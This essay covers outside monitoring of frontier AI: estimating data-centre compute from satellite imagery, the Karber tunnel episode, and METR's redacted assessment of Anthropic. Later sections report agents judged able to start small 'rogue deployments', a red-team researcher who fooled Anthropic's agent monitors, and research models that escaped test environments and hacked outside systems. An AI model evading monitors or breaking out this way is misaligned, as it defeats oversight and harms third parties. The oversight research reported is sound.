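Monitors can only benchmark a model they can run. The data centres where companies train models are easier to study from outside because they are huge, give off a lot of heat and usually need permits. Studying them is the part of AI monitoring most like traditional open-source investigation, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes it as open-source intelligence.

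### From cooling fans to chips

In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a public database of large AI data centres. It began with 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025) and now covers 96 in several countries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate the number of chips from photographs.

The researchers usually hear of a site through a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings, and matched them to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to show when builders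 clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy sharper images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

The cooling equipment reveals the power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre needs enough cooling to remove it. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. Then:

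IT power = heat capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity for the computing equipment alone, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

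Permits are also useful where the cooling is hard to see. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American sites normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly falls below it.

The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

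Epoch usually multiplies each chip's power draw by 1.74 to account for the memory, networking and other equipment around it. If a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1.2 kilowatts each, it can therefore run about 48,000 chips. If they are Nvidia B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's older H100, the site has the computing power of about 120,000 H100s. Epoch calls these "H100-equivalents" and uses them to compare sites with different chips.

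Epoch often doesn't know which chips are inside a data center. It infers them from estimates of what each company has bought, and assumes that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

Epoch estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and the rest for construction and land. The 100 MW site would cost $3.8 billion. Because this figure is calculated from the power estimate, it can't be used to check the power estimate. Epoch used $44 billion per gigawatt when the database began, so a site's estimated cost could fall by 14 per cent without any change at the site.

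### How wrong each step can be

Based on product specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. The differences were smaller where Epoch had another estimate to compare, with the model's figures between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so this is not a fully independent test. Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

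Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch collected six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147 megawatts.

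The type of chip matters at least as much as the power. In Epoch AI's database, Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while a Huawei site in China has about 480. An analyst who knew a site's power exactly but guessed the wrong chips could misestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

National and company totals are even less certain because nobody has found every site. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW.

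### Checking construction, and selling forecasts

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* infers less from its images. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, compared a company's announcements with dated images. In October 2024 the Gulf company Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a free satellite image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare earth where part of the foundations should be, and the steel was still unfinished in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also changed its schedule, first promising an operational site by the third quarter of 2025 and later giving December 2026 for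 an initial phase.

The same method can show whether a company keeps to its permits. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits under consideration covered only 15. Counting turbines requires no statistical model, so the count is stronger evidence than any estimate of the chips inside. Using its cooling method, Epoch estimated the site's power at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

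The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for checking construction than for measuring computing. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers it cites, argued in 2024 that images show little about power use or the number and type of chips. Epoch's results address the objection about power fairly well, but not the one about chip types, which Epoch mostly infers from sales.

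SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also uses satellite images, but it sells its data-centre model to companies instead of publishing it. A customer can compare the forecasts with what happens later, but outsiders can't find out which assumption caused an error. The results therefore aren't OSINT in the sense of findings that others can check, even if they are more accurate than Epoch's.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates how many wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can process with its advanced equipment. The conservative figure is 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. From this the firm works out how many of Huawei's Ascend AI chips SMIC could make. Factory output limits the total number of chips in China's Ascend data centres, so it is a useful check on estimates from satellite images.

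### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch's method to one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone buildings have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left them out of the estimate. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

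They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others the fans have coloured "ghosts", because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. The database entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, puts the power in use at 170 MW. This is well below 286 MW because one building had not opened and because Epoch assumes that only about 76 per cent of the racks are occupied, which is the rate reported for the surrounding district.

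Huawei's sales suggest that these buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100. Together the chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by computing power, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has roughly 7 per cent of its capacity.

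The interval is wide, but even at the top of it Horinger would be far behind, with 13 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power. If Epoch had also overestimated Colossus 2 by a factor of 1.4, the share would be only 18 per cent.

Cottier and Bye checked their chip count against Huawei's total sales. By August, Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of the 910C chips available, which is plausible for a flagship site. This check could reveal an impossible chip count, but it is less likely to reveal a wrong chip type, because they based their assumption about the chip type on the same sales estimates.

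Peak speed also somewhat overstates how much training the Huawei chips can do. Most leading companies train in an 8-bit floating-point format called FP8, and the 910C has no built-in support for it, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes. Comparing useful training work might therefore put Horinger further behind.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

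A data centre's speed is the starting point for estimating training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch puts a site's average electricity use at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, but electricity use is not a measure of utilisation because waiting chips still draw power.

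Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, to test the formula. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. Each chip had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format Meta used, and utilisation was about 40 per cent. The formula gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16 per cent above Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

For most closed models the company publishes none of these inputs. Suppose a monitor knows from satellite images that a company has a site with about 100,000 chips of this speed, and that a new model came out some months after the site opened. Both of these cases fit the evidence:

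| | Whole site, long run | Half the site, short run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Peak speed, operations per second | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Time | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 60 days (5.18 million seconds) |
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |

The larger result is 4.4 times the smaller, although no single input differs by more than a factor of two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, so the gap equals about a year of growth.

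The gap can also have legal consequences. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The long run is well above that threshold and the short run is below it. The law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may happen at a different site, so even a perfect estimate of the main run might not show whether the law applies.

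A monitor can still give a probability. The midpoint between the two cases on a logarithmic scale is 1.6 × 10^26. Suppose the monitor is 80 per cent sure of the number of chips to within a factor of 1.7, of the utilisation to within 1.25 and of the time to within 1.5. The combined error would reach a factor of 3.2 only if all three errors were at their limits in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the combined 80 per cent range is a factor of about 2 either way, or 8 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26. The chance that the run passed 10^26 is then about 82 per cent. That is just inside the "very likely" range in ICD 203, but confidence should be low because the margins are themselves guesses.

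Errors that affect every estimate in the same way don't cancel out. A monitor who always assumes that a company devotes a whole site to one run will overestimate the training compute of all its models, and Anthropic has said that public estimates of its training compute were typically too high. Another such error comes from the data sheet, where Nvidia usually advertises a speed that relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. That speed is double what is available for most training, so anyone who copies it into the formula doubles the result.

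### Why compute is weak evidence of capability

Even an exact figure for training compute would leave considerable doubt about a model's capability. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, took less than a tenth as many operations to train and did better on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. A monitor who ranked the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. Training methods also keep improving, so the level of capability that corresponds to a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, rises each year.

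Estimates for a whole data centre are a less direct guide to capability, because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. If all the chips at Horinger worked on a single training run at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 18 days. But Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different users. Outsiders often don't know which AI company rents a site.

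Physical evidence is more useful for setting an upper limit. Even at the top of Epoch's interval and with perfect utilisation, Horinger's chips could perform only about 2.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. A monitor could therefore reject a claim that Huawei had trained a model there in that time with ten times as many operations, without knowing anything about the model.

### Phillip Karber and the Chinese tunnels

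In 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon strategist, estimated the size of China's nuclear arsenal from the tunnels that protect it. *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*, a *Washington Post* story carried by The Fiscal Times, describes how about two dozen students spent three years going through satellite images, military journals, blogs, a restricted army manual and television dramas about missile troops. Chinese state television had reported more than 3,000 miles of tunnels. Karber argued from the tunnels and the growing number of missiles that China could have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most estimates were between 80 and 400.

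The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis replied in a letter that "nuclear weapons are not made with tunnel spoil". The *Post* did not print the letter, but Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) reproduces it. Warheads need plutonium, and China had produced its military plutonium in only two reactors, which stopped by 1991. Leaked US government estimates put the total at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the lowest figure Lewis considered, 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 700 warheads. Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 warheads would take 9 to 12 tonnes.

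Kristensen, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, also found mistakes in the details. The study had counted all of China's ballistic missiles, although many carried conventional explosives. It identified a valley near Kunming as a base for long-range missiles, but when Kristensen placed a picture of the launcher on the satellite image, the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. The site looked more like a munitions depot.

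Some of Karber's figures appeared to come from China. *The Sources of Karber’s Sources* (Kulacki, 2011) traced them from Chinese bloggers to a 1995 article in a Hong Kong magazine, and from there to a 1986 article in a British journal by Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer. Hahn had written that 44 per cent of China's nuclear weapons were bombs and 34 per cent were strategic missiles, and the magazine gave 40 and 34 per cent. This was apparently circular reporting, in which an old American estimate returned to the United States as Chinese evidence. The magazine's total of 2,350 warheads had also spread through an internet newsgroup, where Zheng (1996) reposted it in *China's Nuclear Arsenal*. Lewis published a rebuttal of that number in 2004 and had to update it five years later (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

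The tunnels were real, but they were poor evidence of a large arsenal. Zhang argues in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that China built them to protect a few hundred weapons from a first strike, and the Carnegie Endowment (2011) published a similar argument. A country with few warheads has more reason to hide them well. Long tunnels are about as likely with a small arsenal as with a large one, so by Bayes' rule they should hardly change the odds that the arsenal is large.

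Karber argued in his defence that nobody outside China knew the true number. He warned that the United States had once offered Russia 20,000 canisters for its warheads, based on American estimates, and Russian generals had asked for 40,000. Estimates can be far too low, but China's limited supply of plutonium still ruled out 3,000 warheads. Kristensen's *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* reported that in 2012 the head of US Strategic Command also rejected the high figures and put the arsenal at "several hundred".

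The critics were right about 2011, but their limit no longer holds. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China now has about 620 warheads, more than twice Kristensen's 2011 figure of 240 but only a fifth of 3,000. A later head of Strategic Command said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). Analysts have since faced the tunnel problem again with China's new missile silos. They can count the silos in satellite images but can't confirm that each will hold a missile (War on the Rocks).

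In AI monitoring, buildings correspond to the tunnels and chips to the plutonium. Cottier and Bye avoided Karber's mistake by leaving out the North zone at Horinger, where the buildings looked right but lacked the cooling for AI chips, and by comparing their total with Huawei's sales. But their upper limit will go out of date much faster than Lewis's. China had made no military plutonium for 20 years when Lewis did his calculation, whereas Horinger's estimated computing power more than quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026.

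## Finding out about unreleased models when the company controls access

### The Minab strike and the missing satellite images

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Over the next few days, investigators at the *New York Times*, Bellingcat, the *Washington Post* and the BBC used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school. They used videos to identify the missile as a Tomahawk, which made the United States the probable attacker. President Trump denied it, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said that open source was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". By early April many news organisations had reported that a US military investigation also held the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access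 to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

Much of the imagery came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose 200-odd satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how the company restricted access. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and Kuwait by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped the feeds indefinitely, with effect from 8 March, and said it would release individual images only for urgent needs or in the public interest.

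Planet said the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold pictures voluntarily. American licences also let the government order a company to withhold them, a power known as shutter control, but it has never formally done so. It may not have needed to, since defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick said the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that a delay mainly affected how certain his team could be at first, and that its findings would need more careful qualification until the pictures arrived.

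Investigators found other sources. Some bought images from Airbus or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Bellingcat used radar data from a free European satellite to map damage. The *Washington Post* used satellite pictures published by Iran, which had an obvious interest in exaggerating the damage. It checked them against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones and found them consistent. The paper identified damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

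SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had reopened its archive about four months after the first restrictions. Planet's satellites had kept taking pictures throughout, so researchers could reconstruct what they had missed.

A monitor who wants to know about an unreleased AI model depends on the company that has it, much as an analyst who uses satellite images depends on an imagery supplier. The analyst may be able to turn to another supplier, such as Airbus, but the monitor can't, because only the company has the model. The company also may not keep an archive that it will open later.

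### What public testing misses

Companies often have a working model for months before they sell it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company demonstrated o3 four months before customers could use a version of it. Anthropic was already testing Mythos when *Fortune* found the draft announcement. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

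Some models never come out. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and a British MP's question in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) refers to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. Outsiders can't use these examples to calculate an average delay, because they know about them only through a company's announcement or a leak.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay can hide. On METR's November trend, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If a company's internal models follow the same trend and are three months ahead of its products, their time horizons are about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). With a seven-month lead, they are about 3.8 times as long.

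A constant delay between developing a model and releasing it shifts the public trend line without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts the slope too. Suppose the delay grows from two months to five over a year. That year's releases then cover only nine months of internal progress, so if capabilities inside the company grow at a steady tenfold a year, the releases show only 5.6-fold growth. A monitor who saw only the releases could conclude that progress had slowed when the company had just become more cautious about releasing models.

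Anthropic's test results give some direct evidence about the size of the gap. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed. By April 2026, Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware, which reported the results, pointed out that nobody had audited them and that Anthropic had published them only days after filing to go public.

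Including internal models can also change the apparent trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the recent internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

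Companies can also run their models with far more computing power than customers can afford, as OpenAI did with o3. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates the difference at something like 10,000-fold, but outsiders cannot check this.

Government testing fills part of the gap. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament on 3 December that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment. But companies submit models voluntarily, and in September Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest one, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Tests prompted by a planned release may also miss models that a company keeps for itself.

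### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has come closest to measuring what happens inside AI companies. Its first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary of the findings, *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. METR thought the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the ability to hide a large one from a company looking for it.

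In a second investigation, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing use and staff numbers. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

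Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The investigators therefore relied on the company's records of its own tests. The dates on which each model became available to most employees were among the most useful records. These dates let METR put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its products, which avoids the distortion caused by changes in the delay before release.

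METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case depends largely on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimated speed-up therefore depends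 on how far apart in difficulty the analyst places the tasks, which illustrates Gregory Lewis's objection to capability scales.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, in which case 1.9 is too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic's progress was fairly slow until late 2025, which may exaggerate the speed-up since then.

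METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If Anthropic's pace doubled, that means it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI's help. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

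In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but even if the figure were exactly right, the company as a whole could be moving less than twice as fast. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up 12-fold and the rest to waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

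Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative.

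In a companion review of the same August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Weighing a conclusion without most of its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended heavily on it. The assessment contains a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Either the table or a note in the text describes every redaction that mattered to the conclusions.

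The table helps because two reports can reach the same conclusion with very different public support. Both might put the chance of a claim at 80 per cent, although the published evidence alone would bring a careful reader to 75 per cent in the first and only 55 per cent in the second. Hidden evidence makes up the difference. A reader who doubts the evaluator's judgement still has most of the support for the claim in the first report and almost none in the second, but can't tell which situation they are in without a description of the hidden evidence.

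METR's findings differ in how well the public evidence supports them. The published index scores support the claim that Anthropic has accelerated, since even the lowest alternative estimate is above 1. They are much weaker evidence of a doubling, because a reader with only those scores could defend 1.4. The finding that matters most for forecasts has even less public support. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. On the Admiralty Code, B2 would be fair for the acceleration and B3 for the absence of bottlenecks, because only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence for the second claim.

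The news reports left out these differences. In its summary line, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without giving the range or mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Listing the redactions can't remove the bias that comes from letting the company choose them. Readers can't easily guess the direction of that bias, because a company may want its progress to look fast to investors and slow to regulators. The company could also redact METR's descriptions of the redactions, and METR warns that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they cover. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Mowshowitz does report, reassuringly,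 that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### The companies' reasons for confidentiality

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors.

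Confidential material can also leak from an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

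The safety argument for secrecy is hard to dismiss. If Anthropic has found a way to do research twice as fast, publishing the method would probably speed up its rivals, including those that take fewer precautions. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how much secrecy the safety argument alone would justify.

On 27 November, the House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but said it did not prevent Anthropic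 from showing the committee the report in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound. Letting a few MPs read a document in confidence won't speed up a rival unless somebody leaks it. The refusal therefore needs a further reason, such as doubt about the committee's security, and White's letter doesn't give one.

A second way to narrow a restriction, suggested by the satellite case, is to limit how long it lasts. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that Planet should not help an enemy choose targets, but he thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted that an indefinite one was necessary. Since 2020, US rules have required that limits on imagery apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". AI companies could apply the same test to redactions. A training method that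 gives a company an advantage in October 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and METR could then publish the redacted passages if its agreement allowed it.

### Who sets the terms

On 15 October, while METR's investigation was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. These embedded assessors can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, on company hardware and in company offices, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026).

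| Arrangement | Who chooses the scope | Who can redact | Who can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR controls its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic can decline requests for data | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it did | Anthropic has no veto over publication |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |
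| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, within the access that four companies granted | METR's summary gives no terms | METR's summary gives no terms |

Lacking a veto constrains a company less if it can still redact broadly. Anthropic's October terms allow it to require only narrow redactions. But for the November assessment, which METR had started two months before those terms became public, Anthropic could require redaction of any non-public information, which in a report about a company's internal data is nearly everything except the conclusions. Whether "narrow" is stricter in practice will become clear only when METR publishes work done entirely under the new terms.

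OpenAI has the right to request a delay. An assessor can presumably refuse, but one that wants to be invited back has a reason to agree. A few weeks can matter when a company releases several models a year. Strick's point about the first 72 hours applies here on a longer timescale, because a finding about a model is most useful before the company releases the model or uses it to help develop the next one.

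Limits on a report's scope can be harder to notice than redactions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February assessment of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Publishing that judgement is good evidence of METR's independence. But the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of its public report, so the review does not amount to approval of that decision.

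Terms also differ between evaluators working with the same company. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A statement that "independent evaluators" examined a model can therefore refer to quite different amounts of checking.

The table's questions also apply to AVERI's audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI is a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded to develop auditing of frontier AI companies. It has proposed that auditors state an "assurance level", ranging from a time-limited look at particular systems to continuous checks that would catch a company trying to deceive the auditor. Readers can learn from the level how thoroughly an auditor could investigate, but they also need to know who could cut or withhold the results.

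Regulation has not settled how much access evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. It also finds that evaluators often lack access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator can have some of these without the others. At Anthropic, METR had eleven weeks and a great deal of information but did not run the unreleased models, whereas for the Frontier Risk Report it could test internal models directly.

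### When access produces evidence

By September several leading companies had promised access to outside evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Access gives evaluators the opportunity to learn something, but to produce evidence they have to run a test that could have come out differently and let other people see enough of it to judge.

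In one METR experiment, a researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to reason in readable text to solve hard problems. Readers can follow that argument and disagree with it, which they couldn't do if METR had reported only that it had inspected the monitoring and found it adequate.

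Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outsiders should use their access to produce and publish new evidence. Readers will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publication also lets competitors learn from one another's safety work, brings in scientists who have much less to gain from faster AI development than company employees do, and exposes evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company.

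METR's assessment at Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of that standard. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the realistic alternative was no assessment at all, and that the redacted version revealed things nobody outside had known, including the speed-up with internal models counted. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it weakens each time the arrangement is repeated, because people who never see an evaluator's evidence cannot learn how good its judgement is.

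The computer scientist Thorsten Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because results from tests of unreleased models mostly stay inside the laboratories. Holz gives the example of a series of incidents in 2026 in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The public learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. Holz credits the companies for that, but says nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

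Outsiders later examined one of the incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR published an investigation in August. It withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the events about as well as METR's staff. Holz is still right about discovery, because an investigation that starts after a disclosure can't show how many incidents companies failed to notice or chose not to report. In September, a House of Commons committee chair asked the government whether its reporting requirements were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

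### The evaluators' own secrets

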